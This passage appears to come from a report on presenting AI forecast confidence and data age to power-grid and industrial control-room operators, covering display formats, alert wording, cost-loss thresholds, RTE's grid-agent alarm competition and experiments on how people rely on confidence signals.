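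A dot plot shows the probability and the range together. The software divides the forecast into 20 equally likely outcomes and draws a dot for each, so every dot stands for a 5% chance. An operator who counts four dots beyond the 1,000 MW limit knows that the forecast gives a 20% chance of an overload. The plot suits a single decision, such as whether to prepare for the evening peak, but drawing one for every five minutes of a forecast would fill the screen. Rare events are also easy to miss. A 1% chance of an overload usually produces no dot beyond the limit, which could look like no risk.

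Whatever the format, the graph should show the limit. IEA Wind Task 51's *Kick-off Meeting Workstream Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2022), from an international group on forecasting for weather-driven energy systems, suggests highlighting critical thresholds. It also raises the question of whether forecasters should move from predicting generation to predicting its effects. For the line, that would mean showing the chance of an overload first, since the operator has to prevent overloads.

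### Wording and past accuracy

Words can convey confidence over the phone and in the text of a language-model assistant, where a graph may not fit. But two operators can take "probably" to mean different things, and Steyvers and colleagues found that readers are more confident in an answer when its wording is more confident. A company can limit these problems by fixing a short vocabulary, giving each term a range, and printing the figure next to the term, as in "probably (80%)". Ljungberg and Kjellberg also cite advice to combine words with a numerical range, because many people find probabilities hard to interpret.

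Which outcome the display names also matters. People respond more favourably to an 80% chance of staying below the limit than to a 20% chance of exceeding it, though the two are the same. Ljungberg and Kjellberg at first had a guideline that displays should communicate both positive and negative outcomes, but dropped it because most participants in a design workshop could not work out how to apply it and no operator had asked for it. For a line with a fixed limit, the guideline is simple to apply, and showing "80% below limit, 20% above" takes only a few extra characters.

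Past accuracy lets an operator check whether the tool has been right about 80% of the time when it reported 80% confidence. It can't replace a confidence figure for this evening's forecast, and an overall average can hide poor results in unusual conditions. Accuracy in conditions like the present ones is more useful, but there may be too few similar cases to measure it reliably. Operators in the Chalmers study disagreed about whether to show past accuracy at all.

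### What paper-mill operators said

Ljungberg and Kjellberg carried out their study in 2026 with the automation company ABB and operators at Holmen's Braviken paper mill in Sweden. When the mill switches to brighter paper, operators must decide when to start bleaching the pulp. The bleached pulp takes 3 to 14 hours to replace the old pulp in the storage towers, and operators estimate the time from a fixed table. They tend to start early because pulp that is too dark can halt production, while pulp that is too bright needs only a little dye. Starting early wastes bleaching chemicals, and a good forecast of brightness would let them start later.

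The researchers interviewed six operators at the mill, none of whom used a predictive system. They also spent half a day in the control room of another pulp mill, Södra Cell, mostly with one operator. Ten designers, engineering students and design students at ABB then tried to turn the draft guidelines into sketches. Four operators from a different shift at Holmen later tried an interactive prototype that used invented data.

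In the interviews, operators wanted to know how likely a prediction was to be right and whether the system considered the same factors as they did. They disagreed about whether it would help to see the system's past accuracy. One said that without it he would take the predictions with a pinch of salt. Another said that conditions always change, so a record of past successes would give a false sense of security.

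The prototype showed a brightness forecast as a line surrounded by blur, with a confidence percentage on a gauge. The researchers chose blur because they judged it more intuitive than circular symbols, although the symbols had done better in Karagappa's follow-up. Cards at the top listed the inputs, information icons explained the confidence figure, and a second screen compared past forecasts with what had happened. Operators could also change an input, such as the volume of pulp, and see how the forecast changed.

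The prototype displayed a confidence of 42%, which most of the four operators correctly took as the probability that the forecast would match the outcome. One thought that even a 42% forecast was more reliable than the mill's manual method. Another said that the number meant little without context. The operators wanted to know whether the predicted brightness was acceptable for the order, and whether confidence was low because of too little data, seasonal changes in the wood, or badly calibrated instruments.

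They were right to ask for more information, because brightness is measured on a continuous scale and the probability of a "match" depends on how close counts as matching. A 42% chance might be impressive if a match means landing within a tenth of a unit, but useless if it means landing within five units. After the test, the researchers added the desired brightness to the display and expanded the explanation of the confidence score.

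Seeing the inputs and changing them both increased the operators' trust. Several correctly read the blur as a margin of error, but one did not understand the colours around the curve. Another found the graph easy to follow but also wanted the percentage.

**Past accuracy.** All four operators valued the record of past forecasts, and most saw it as the main basis for trusting the system over time. One reason was that the mill's present system makes it hard to look up earlier decisions and their results. The operators responded more favourably than the people interviewed, but they were a different group, and they were looking at a working screen instead of imagining one.

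The final guidelines say that a design should:

1. fit the users' context, experience, needs and tasks;
2. reduce mental load and clutter;
3. provide indicators of certainty and confidence;
4. explain predictions clearly;
5. show historical performance;
6. allow what-if analysis.

None of the six covers data age, although one operator raised a closely related problem. He said the mill rarely calibrated its sensors, and he would find it hard to trust a system that used their readings.

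The study is too small to settle which format works best. On a scale from −2 to +2, the prototype's average scores were 0.9 for usefulness, 1.0 for satisfaction, and 0.67 for comprehensibility and trustworthiness. One of the four operators gave negative ratings throughout. Three of the four had at least 20 years' experience. The operators mostly stayed silent when asked to think aloud, and several asked about AI in general instead of commenting on the display. All of them saw the same design, so the study doesn't show whether a percentage works better than a frequency, or whether blur works better than a plain band. The thesis concludes that communicating uncertainty supports appropriate reliance, but it bases this on what operators said they would do. The researchers did not measure whether operators accepted right forecasts and rejected wrong ones.

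### Clock times, borders and blanks

The simplest format for data age is a clock time, such as "measured 14:00". Operators can match it against logs and repeat it to a colleague on the phone, but they have to subtract it from the present time, which is easy to get wrong in a hurry. Elapsed time, such as "20 min ago", avoids the subtraction, but if the screen freezes, the counter freezes too, and the screen keeps showing "10 seconds ago" however old the data gets. A clock time remains true on a frozen screen. Showing both, as in "14:00 (20 min ago)", takes little space for one reading, though fifty counters ticking on one display would be distracting.

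Colours and borders show that something is wrong without hiding the value. Schneider Electric's *Stale data and error indicators* describes a power-monitoring product in which a yellow border marks stale data and an orange one marks a fault in communications, security access or configuration. An operator can spot a border among many values, but the border doesn't show how old the data is, so a reading one minute past its limit looks the same as one that has been frozen since yesterday.

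Greying out a value suggests that it is no longer valid but leaves it legible. However, the lower contrast makes it harder to read just when the operator may want the last known figure. Grey is also a poor choice if the control room already uses it for equipment that is out of service.

Removing an old value prevents operators from mistaking it for a current one, but it also removes useful evidence. A reading of 960 MW at 14:00 remains a true record that the line was close to its limit at that time. A blank field might also look like a display fault. Removing old advice is easier to justify than removing an old measurement, because "no action needed" is a claim about the present that the old data no longer supports.

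### One indicator or two

Confidence and data age both affect how far an operator should trust the advice, so a designer might combine them into one score or coloured light. An operator then has less to check, which helps most when scanning dozens of lines. A sound way to combine them is to recalculate the probability of an overload to include the added uncertainty from the old reading. An operator can use that probability to decide whether a line needs attention.

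Averaging confidence and data freshness is unsound. In the earlier example, the tool showed 90% confidence, and 49 of its 50 inputs (98%) were within their allowed age. The average is 94%, so adding information about a dead meter would have made the advice look more trustworthy than the confidence figure alone.

Even a correct figure that combines data age and model confidence doesn't show operators which remedy they need. They can refresh an old reading or phone the substation, but model uncertainty requires an independent check. Confusing the two problems can be dangerous, because a simulation that starts from the frozen 960 MW reading would appear to confirm the wrong advice.

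A reasonable compromise is to show the combined probability once, with its cause directly beside it. The operators at Holmen asked for something similar because they wanted to know why the system was unsure. Where there is no room for words, separate symbols for confidence and data age are better than one blended score.

### Rewriting the message from the line example

At 14:20, twenty minutes after the link to the line's meter failed, the tool in the invented example still shows something like this:

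> Line at 96%. No action needed. Confidence 90%.

A better version would read:

> LINE FLOW NOT CONFIRMED SINCE 14:00
> Last reading: 960 MW (limit 1,000 MW), measured 14:00, 20 min ago. Allowed age: 1 min.
> Earlier advice "no action needed" withdrawn.
> Phone the substation for the present flow.

The changes are as follows:

- The first line states the problem. The old message presented a past reading as the present state of the line.
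- Megawatts replace "96%", so nobody can confuse the loading with the confidence figure, and the limit next to it shows how little margin there was.
- The measurement time appears in both forms. The allowed age shows that 20 minutes is too long for this meter, which an operator could not tell from the age alone.
- The 90% is gone, because it applied only to current readings.
- The message withdraws the earlier advice openly. If the advice simply vanished, an operator who had read it at 14:05 might still be relying on it.
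- The last line gives the remedy for old data.

The new message is much longer, which is acceptable if it appears only when an important reading has expired. When the readings are current and the forecast itself is doubtful, as on the evening described at the start of this section, the operator needs a different message:

> LINE MAY EXCEED ITS LIMIT AT 18:00
> There is a 20% chance that flow will be above the 1,000 MW limit and an 80% chance that it will be below. The forecast is 980 MW, and 9 in 10 outcomes fall between 940 and 1,020 MW.
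> All readings are current. Cloud over the solar farms makes the forecast uncertain.
> Check with a power-flow study and prepare a remedy.

Here the probability refers to a named event and gives both outcomes. The third line rules out a data fault, so the operator does not waste time phoning the substation. These wordings are based on the arguments above and still need to be tested with operators.

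### Colours, clutter and the first screen

New signals have to fit in with the colours a control room already uses. At Södra Cell, alarms differed in colour and sound according to their importance, and most of the alarms Ljungberg and Kjellberg observed needed no corrective action. If an AI tool used red for low confidence, a doubtful forecast for a lightly loaded line could look like an urgent alarm. Green for high confidence would be worse, because a confident forecast of an overload would appear in a colour that suggests safety. It is better to show confidence with figures, position or pattern and reserve the alarm colours for alarms.

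Vendors also use colours differently. Oracle's *SCADA Data Quality Codes and Colors* lists the colours in its software for managing the load on distribution lines. Valid data appear on green, while data marked suspect, invalid, load or profile appear on red, so an operator has to read the code to tell those four apart. An operator with both Oracle's and Schneider's products would see data problems in red on one screen and in yellow or orange on another. Colours can differ even within Schneider's product, because users can change them in one application, Vista, while the other, Diagrams, keeps the original ones. A company adding an AI tool should therefore compare the tool's colours with those in every program on the operator's desk.

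Ljungberg and Kjellberg cite advice to reduce clutter by removing gridlines, borders and backgrounds and by putting labels on the curves instead of in a legend. They also found that removing elements was not enough. Holmen's less experienced operators had trouble remembering earlier values and knowing what counted as normal. A line at the limit or a shaded target range adds to the graph but gives the operator less to remember.

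That still leaves more information than one screen can hold. Ljungberg and Kjellberg put past accuracy on a second screen because the first would have been too full, but operators then said they wanted to see forecasts and actual outcomes together. According to the EXPLAIN Project's guidebook, explanations inside the process display are easier to relate to what the plant is doing, while separate ones can cause less confusion but compete for the operator's attention. In the project's trial at a German power plant, operators wanted the dashboard for unusual readings to be available on demand rather than always visible.

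For the line, the first screen should show the advice, the limit, one confidence figure labelled with the event it refers to, and any important input that has passed its allowed age, with its measurement time and a remedy. The full list of input ages, the past accuracy in different conditions, the explanation of the model and the what-if controls can go behind a click. An expired reading should never be hidden behind a click or in a note that appears only when the operator points at an icon. People open such details when they already suspect a problem, and FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 did not suspect one.

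## Deciding when to alert the operator or withhold advice

Once a tool can measure its confidence and the age of its inputs, developers have to decide what it should do when its confidence is low or its inputs are old. They have five main options, which they can combine.

| Option | When it is the safer choice | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh the inputs first | A new reading arrives much faster than harm could | The request fails and uses up the time left to act |
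| Show the advice with a mark | The advice is still useful and the operator has time to check it | The operator overlooks the mark |
| Give only the facts | The readings are sound but do not support a recommendation | The operator has to do the analysis under pressure |
| Interrupt the operator | Harm could come before the operator next looks at the display, and there is something to do about it | The alert distracts from a more urgent problem |
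| Withhold the advice | The advice depends on an input that is probably wrong, and the operator has another source | The operator takes silence as a sign that all is well |

The tool should refresh its data first whenever that is fast. If it can get a new value from a meter within seconds, it need not interrupt the operator unless the request fails. The rewritten message in the line example combines three of the other options by interrupting the operator, withdrawing the advice, and giving the last reading as a fact.

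Withholding advice can do harm. Operators can take silence to mean that nothing is wrong, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003, so a tool that withholds advice has to tell them it is doing so. Doubtful inputs are also most common during storms and disturbances, when operators are busiest. If the tool stops advising them then, they have to take on extra work that they may be out of practice at doing unaided. NERC's advice to defer to people when a model's output is uncertain works only if those people have time and another source of information.

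Doubtful advice can also be better than none. If a recommendation is right 70% of the time and an operator in a hurry would choose correctly 60% of the time, withholding the recommendation makes a wrong choice more likely. Developers should compare the advice with what operators would do without it.

### When acting is worth the cost

The cost-loss rule shows when a risk is large enough to justify a remedy. Suppose a remedy costs C and would prevent a loss L, which will otherwise occur with probability p. Acting costs C whatever happens. Waiting costs L with probability p and nothing the rest of the time, an average of p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

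$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

In the line example, suppose that ordering a power station to cut its output costs $20,000, and that an overload would cause $200,000 of damage unless the operator acts. Both figures are invented. The threshold is $20,000 / $200,000, or 10%.

With a three-minute-old reading and no known drift in demand, the chance that the line is over its limit is 2.3%, because the flow has had little time to change. Waiting then costs 4,600 on average, which is less than the remedy, so the operator should wait. At 15 minutes the chance is 16%, waiting costs 32,000, and acting is cheaper. Acting becomes the cheaper choice when the chance passes 10%, which happens when the reading is a little under nine minutes old. The operator should act then if no better information has arrived, so the tool should report the reading as old long before that.

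The result depends heavily on the loss, L, which is usually the hardest figure to estimate. If an overload would cost only 100,000, the threshold doubles to 20% and the 15-minute-old reading no longer justifies acting. L should include only the loss that the remedy would avoid. The rule compares average costs, so a company that could not tolerate a rare blackout may reasonably act at a lower probability.

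People can use information about a forecast's uncertainty without training, at least in a simple task. In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information* (2006), Roulston, Bolton and colleagues had 51 students decide each night whether to salt roads. Salting cost 1,000 tokens, and the penalty for leaving roads unsalted on a freezing night ranged from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens depending on the weekday. The probability of freezing above which salting was worthwhile therefore ranged from 50% down to 10%. Students who were shown the uncertainty of each night's forecast made choices with higher expected profit and less risk than those who knew only the average error. Adding the exact probability of freezing brought no significant further gain. The students had no other work to do, and the forecasts they received were perfectly calibrated.

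### What a two-minute check is worth

The operator can also phone the substation before deciding. Suppose the call takes two minutes and gives the true flow. Suppose also that if the line is overloaded, the damage has a 10% chance of occurring during the call. The operator then pays for the remedy only if the line is overloaded. The average cost is p × (0.1 × 200,000 + 0.9 × 20,000), or p × 38,000.

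| Age of reading and trend in demand | Chance of overload | Wait | Act now | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes, no drift | 2.3% | 4,600 | 20,000 | 900 |
| 15 minutes, no drift | 16% | 32,000 | 20,000 | 6,100 |
| 15 minutes, rising | 40% | 80,000 | 20,000 | 15,200 |
| 15 minutes, falling | 4% | 8,000 | 20,000 | 1,500 |

Checking first results in the smallest loss in every row, including those where the risk is too small to justify the remedy. A tool should therefore have a much lower probability threshold for recommending a check than for recommending the remedy.

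The advantage of checking first shrinks as the danger becomes more immediate. With no drift at 15 minutes, checking is better than acting at once unless the chance of damage during the call exceeds about 58%. If demand is rising, that threshold falls to about 17%. The calculation also leaves out the operator's time, which matters when twenty meters fail together and the operator can't call about each one. A check can also be wrong, as in 2003, when a tree-trimming crew reported the wrong line. Even if the answer were 99% and correct, the operator still wouldn't know what would happen in the next 15 minutes.

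### A competition in asking for help

In 2021 the French transmission operator RTE ran a competition to test whether AI agents operating a simulated grid could call for help in time. Marot (2022) explains in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* that agents from earlier rounds had improved but still could not run a grid unattended. RTE therefore wanted an assistant that would warn an operator when it was likely to fail.

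*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition's design and results. About 100 participants entered. Their agents ran a simulated grid through 24 test weeks in five-minute steps, switching connections and adjusting power stations, while a simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. Agents were supposed to send an alarm when they had low confidence in their own actions, and to name which of three areas was in trouble.

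The organisers modelled the operator's attention as a budget to discourage constant alarms. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget refilled at 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent that had used its whole budget had to wait 16 hours before it could send another alarm.

Alarms made up 30% of the final score and operating costs the other 70%. The alarm score for each week worked as follows:

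- An agent that avoided a blackout received 100 points.
- If a blackout occurred, an alarm counted only if the agent had sent it between 10 and 60 minutes earlier. It earned up to 100 points, with the most for a warning 35 minutes ahead, and a third less if it named the wrong area.
- A blackout without a valid alarm cost 200 points.

The ten-minute cutoff reflects the time an operator needs to study the problem. The best two agents each got through 16 of the 24 weeks without a blackout:

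| | Winner | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

In six of the seven blackouts without a valid alarm, the agent's last alarm came only ten minutes before the collapse, often after an attack on a high-voltage line. In the seventh, the second-placed agent sent its last alarm 75 minutes ahead and then ran out of budget. Some successes were partly luck, because the agent ran out of budget just after an alarm that happened to be well timed. Judging from the published scores, eight of the nine valid alarms also appear to have named the wrong area, which could have sent an operator to study the wrong part of the grid.

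The winning agent sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over about 130 simulated days, and valid alarms preceded only five blackouts. Many of the other alarms probably marked real trouble that the agent then resolved, but an operator called in each time would have seen mostly false alarms.

These alarms also came mainly from rules, so they were not calibrated confidence signals. The winning agent searched for up to four actions in sequence to relieve an overload and sent an alarm if it found none. The second-placed agent combined rules with a trained model that scored how appropriate an alarm would be. The third-placed agent searched through possible future states to spot critical situations early, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025).

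Marot and colleagues found that warnings became harder to get right when the agent acted more skilfully. They applied the same simple alarm rule to an agent that did nothing and to one that tested remedies in simulation. The rule warned successfully in 14 of 24 monthly scenarios for the passive agent but only 10 for the active one. Adding a simulation of possible line losses raised these counts to 21 and 13. An untreated overload usually leads to failure, so a passive agent's failures are easy to predict. A more skilful agent fixes these easy cases, and simple rules miss the failures that remain.

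No operator took part in the competition, so nobody took over after an alarm, and a valid warning improved the agent's score without preventing the blackout. Every alarm used the same amount of the fixed budget, whether it was useful or false and whether it came on a quiet night or during a storm. The competition measured whether agents could predict their own failures within that budget, but not whether a person would trust them or could use their warnings.

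### What became of the idea

The 2023 competition kept the idea in a different form, called alerts. Grid2Op, the simulation software used for the competitions, rewards or penalises alerts only when an attack disconnects a line or the grid blacks out. An example agent from RTE (2023) simulates the loss of each line the opponent might attack and raises alerts for the worst cases. These alerts are more useful to an operator than a general call for help because they identify the line whose loss would need a prepared response. The scoring code from RTE (2023) combines alerts with operating costs and the use of renewable energy.

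Other researchers trained separate models to predict when an agent would fail. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) used about 40,000 simulated failures by three agents to predict grid failures 5, 15 and 25 minutes ahead, with 87% accuracy. That accuracy would be too low for a control-room alarm. If the model wrongly flagged 13% of safe moments and ran every five minutes, it would produce about 37 false alarms a day.

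AINETUS is an open-source assistant that grew out of the European research project AI4REALNET. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* lists the move from simulation to real-world operation, including alerts to the operator, among the assistant's use cases. LF Energy, an open-source foundation, describes the assistant's recommendations as "uncertainty-aware". The project's evaluation plan, summarised by the European Union's research database CORDIS, includes protocols for measuring people's workload and trust, which were only assumptions in the 2021 competition.

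### Whether to act when the forecast is uncertain

Some designers recommend acting whenever uncertainty is high. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) present a model for leaks while a ship refuels with compressed hydrogen. Seven neural networks estimate the leak rate from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. A second model then forecasts how the gas will spread, and the operator sees a map of the forecast and its uncertainty. As the forecast approaches the concentration at which hydrogen can burn, the display recommends steps such as ventilation or slower refuelling. A separate shutdown system without AI stops refuelling if the sensors detect that concentration.

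Flehmig and colleagues advise operators to act conservatively when uncertainty is high by triggering a safety barrier. They argue that this adds no risk, because the automatic shutdown still works whatever the operator does. This advice is sound when the barrier is cheap. If ventilation cost 500 and avoided a shutdown costing 50,000, it would be worth using whenever the probability of a shutdown exceeded 1%.

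It fails where a false trip is expensive. Suppose the only way to protect the power line is to cut off customers at a cost of 150,000. The threshold rises to 75%, but with the 15-minute-old reading the chance of an overload is only 16%. Cutting customers off would cost 150,000 to avoid an average loss of 32,000. The conservative action is also less clear on a grid, because disconnecting a line pushes its power onto other lines, whereas stopping the flow of hydrogen usually makes a ship safer.

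High uncertainty alone is therefore a poor trigger, because a wide forecast range that stays far below the limit may need no response. The chance of crossing the limit is a better one. The hydrogen model's ranges were also too wide. Its 50% intervals contained 88% of measured concentrations, and its 90% intervals contained 99%. An operator who acted whenever the upper edge of a range reached the limit would activate barriers more often than the stated probability implied.

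By contrast, the model severely underestimated the rate of the largest leaks because it was trained on few examples of them. A low forecast could discourage action when the danger was greatest. Flehmig and colleagues propose monitoring for unfamiliar inputs and rejecting predictions outside the tested range, but leave the details of that monitoring to later work. In such cases the operator should ignore the forecast and rely on the sensors and the shutdown system. The model is a proof of concept based on 32 experiments and simulations of a 5.8-metre channel, and no operators tested it.

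### False alarms and lost trust

False alarms are unavoidable under the cost-loss rule. If a calibrated tool recommends a remedy at a 10% chance of an overload, nine in ten of those warnings will prove unnecessary, even though each was worth acting on. Operators who judge the tool by whether an overload follows may conclude that it is broken and start to ignore it, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

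Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, measured this effect with 2,000 UK residents recruited online. In each of ten rounds, participants saw the probability of an extreme season, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and stated how much of their 500 points they would pay for protection. Unprotected participants lost everything in an extreme season. In the first nine rounds, one group had accurate forecasts, another had many false alarms, and a third had many missed alarms. The tenth forecast was accurate for everyone. The table shows the average offer in that round.

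| Forecasts in the first nine rounds | Offer after a warning | Offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Many false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Many missed alarms | 349 | 202 |

False alarms reduced the response to a warning by only 25 points, a small effect (0.2 standard deviations) and much less than the warnings' track record justified. About 42% of warnings in the false-alarm group had been right, compared with about 75% in the accurate group. Someone who learned those rates and valued protection at its average benefit would have offered about 160 points less. Participants still relied too much on a poor warning system, perhaps because each forecast continued to show a high probability.

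This is weak evidence about control rooms because the participants were not operators, the experiment took about ten minutes, and they had no other alarms to deal with. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite some field studies that found people responded less to tornado warnings after false alarms, and others that found no clear effect. They also cite experiments in which errors damaged trust less when forecasts included probabilities. That is a reason to put "10% chance of overload" in the alert, so that it does not look like a mistake if no overload occurs.

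Sending fewer alerts also has a drawback. Missed alarms led participants to offer more for protection, whether or not they received a warning. An operator who reacted the same way would pay for remedies on afternoons when the line was safe.

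## What experiments outside energy show about people's responses

Researchers have tested confidence signals on online volunteers, students and pilots, in tasks ranging from logic puzzles to landing an aircraft in icing conditions. None of these participants ran a grid or a plant, but the experiments measured whether people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice when they can see how confident the system is. The paper-mill interviews could not measure this.

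### Logic puzzles with fitting and misleading confidence

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles. Participants first chose one of five answers on their own. They then saw an AI system's suggestion, marked with high, medium or low confidence, and could keep or change their answer. The AI system was really a script that the researchers had set to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. Its 50% accuracy was still better than that of people working alone, who got about 26% right in a pilot study.

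The researchers chose the confidence labels too. On eight puzzles the label fitted the advice, with high confidence on a right suggestion or low confidence on a wrong one. On seven the label was misleading, with low confidence on a right suggestion or high confidence on a wrong one. The other five suggestions had medium confidence.

| | Label fitted the advice | Label was misleading |
|---|---|---|
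| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the gain | 18 to 23 points | 0 to 4 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 47% | 25% |

The figures for appropriate reliance also count cases where the person and the AI gave the same answer, and the person became more confident in it if it was right or less confident if it was wrong.

Misleading confidence labels increased both over-reliance and under-reliance. Participants whose first answer was right switched to a wrong suggestion more often when it was marked high confidence. Participants whose first answer was wrong mostly switched to a right suggestion when it was marked high confidence, but mostly kept their wrong answer when it was marked low.

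The label was right for only eight of the 15 puzzles that had a high or low label, barely better than chance, but participants still followed it. A company therefore can't count on operators to ignore a badly calibrated figure.

The experiment can't show whether confidence labels are better than no labels, because every suggestion had one. The fitting and misleading labels also came with different puzzles, always in the same order, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge. Their intervals are narrow because 184 people took part, but 15 puzzles are a small sample of the advice a person might receive.

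Participants also rated the usefulness of each suggestion from 1 to 4. High-confidence suggestions averaged 2.48 and low-confidence ones 1.87, while suggestions with fitting labels averaged 2.21, only slightly above the 2.09 for those with misleading labels. A company that chose between two AI tools by asking operators which was more useful could end up with the more confident tool instead of the better calibrated one.

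Fregosi and colleagues cite a contrary result from 2022. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that exaggerating an AI system's confidence sometimes made people more accurate, because people interpret probabilities imperfectly and the exaggeration can compensate for that. Exaggerating confidence would be a bad idea in a control room, where operators may use the figure to decide whether a remedy is worth its cost. If the tool showed a 5% chance of an overload when the real chance was 15%, an operator who correctly applied a 10% threshold would fail to act.

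### Adding a confidence figure to advice

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for someone with diabetes. Participants answered each question first alone, then after seeing an AI system's suggestion, and finally with one of six aids. The aids included the system's confidence, written explanations and a chart of past performance. Eighteen people used each aid.

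In their second answers, which they gave with the AI system's advice but before they had any aid, participants were about as likely to change their answer when the advice was wrong as when it was right. The system was wrong in 203 cases where the participant had been right, and participants gave up their right answer in 94 of them (46%). It was right in 481 cases where the participant had been wrong, and participants corrected themselves in 200 of them (42%).

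The group that saw confidence levels became more accurate, and a gain that large would be unlikely if the aid had no effect (p = 0.004). Their trust in the system did not rise significantly, which is good because more trust could have made over-reliance worse. But 18 people is a small group, and the aid showed participants their own confidence beside the system's, so either figure could have helped. Some of the gain may also have come from considering each question a third time.

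In their summary, Chen and colleagues also list written explanations and the performance chart among the aids that improved accuracy, but in their results they report no significant gain for either.

*Combining Uncertainty Information With AI Recommendations Supports Calibration With Domain Knowledge* (Subramanian et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which people recruited online identified plants and animals in photographs with the help of an image-recognition model. One group saw only the model's recommendations, and another also saw the probability of each possible label, as a number and as a graphic. The recommendations made people more accurate and more confident. Adding the probabilities increased accuracy significantly without increasing confidence.

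Participants who said they knew more about the subject were less confident when they saw the probabilities. Subramanian et al. consider this appropriate and suggest that knowledgeable people treat the model as a second opinion, while others treat it as an expert. Operators who know their grid well might respond the same way. However, participants rated their own knowledge, and they generally knew more about animals than plants, so differences between the two kinds of photograph may explain part of the result.

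### A calibrated figure that people still used badly

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), 41 students looked for military targets in simulated radar images. Each image appeared for one second. A detection aid then gave its confidence that a target was present, as 75%, 50% or 25%, and the student decided whether there was one. In some trials there was no aid. The confidence figures were perfectly calibrated, so a target was present in 75% of the trials with a 75% figure, and likewise for 50% and 25%.

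Students reported targets more often as the aid's confidence rose, including in images that had no target. The table shows how often they reported a target in those images.

| | No aid | 25% confidence | 50% confidence | 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 36% | 26% | 40% | 63% |
| Poor images | 57% | 41% | 58% | 81% |

If a target is present three times in four and the student can't tell from the image, reporting one is the best choice, even though it will lead to some false alarms. Spain and Bliss are therefore only partly right to describe these false alarms as a drawback of showing confidence.

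On clear images with 75% confidence, students were right about 70% of the time on average. Agreeing with the aid on every trial, without looking at the images, would have made them right 75% of the time. With 25% confidence they were again right about 70% of the time, although always answering "no target" would have been right 75% of the time. The students responded to the figure in the right direction, but they did not know how much weight to give it relative to what they saw. An operator who combines a tool's 80% with a personal impression of the line faces the same difficulty, even with a calibrated display.

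The aid's reputation also affected the students' responses. Some had read that it was an advanced system, and others that it was obsolete. When the images were poor and the aid was 75% confident, the first group reported a target in 20 of 24 trials on average, and the second in 18. A sales presentation or a training course could change how much weight operators give to the same confidence figure.

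### Confidence in the tool and confidence in oneself

In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) asked 121 people recruited online to read short summaries of company earnings calls and predict whether the share price would rise or fall. After making a prediction, participants saw one from an AI system whose stated accuracy was either 51% or 80%. The table shows how often they adopted the system's prediction when it differed from their own.

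| Participant's confidence in the first prediction | Stated accuracy 51% | Stated accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 45% |

Participants' self-confidence affected whether they accepted the AI's predictions more than the system's accuracy figure did. Those who doubted themselves accepted the prediction 40% of the time even at 51% accuracy, which is close to a coin toss on a question with two answers. Those who felt sure of themselves rejected most of the advice even at 80% accuracy. A confidence signal may therefore fail in opposite ways on the same shift, with a new operator accepting nearly everything and a veteran accepting little. Takayanagi and colleagues also describe mixed results from earlier research on confidence displays and explanations, which did not always improve the decisions that people and AI systems made together.

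People's confidence in themselves can also change when they work with an AI system. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people in the United States predict whether a person described in a short profile earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI system, then 40 more alone, and stated their confidence in each. The AI system's accuracy and average confidence were both 80%. Participants were right about 64% of the time on their own.

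While participants worked with the AI system, their average confidence moved towards the system's, narrowing the gap by about 0.4 standard deviations. When they went back to working alone, the gap was still about 0.3 standard deviations narrower than at the start. This happened whether people received advice from the system, shared decisions with it or only watched it decide.

This was harmful for most participants. At the second stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI system, so moving towards its 80% confidence widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy, which had not improved. In the first round, more accurate people were also slightly more confident, but that link disappeared in the later rounds. People with poorly calibrated self-confidence also rejected correct advice from the system more often.

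Half of the participants learned after each question whether they had been right. Their confidence moved less than the others', and by the last round the gap between their confidence and the system's no longer differed significantly from the gap at the start. Operators get this kind of feedback on forecasts, because they later see the actual flow, but they get much less on recommended actions, because nobody sees what would have happened without them.

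No group answered all 120 questions without an AI system, so practice might explain some of the change. The task also carried little risk and required no expertise. But if the finding holds for operators, a company should not treat an operator's agreement with a tool as a fully independent check.

### Instructor pilots with an icing aid

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports an experiment much closer to control-room conditions. It tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a simulator that moved like a real aircraft. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other also saw the aid's continually updated confidence.

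Pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Reversing helps because ice on the tail can require nearly the opposite response to ice on the wings, so persisting with the wrong one makes the situation worse.

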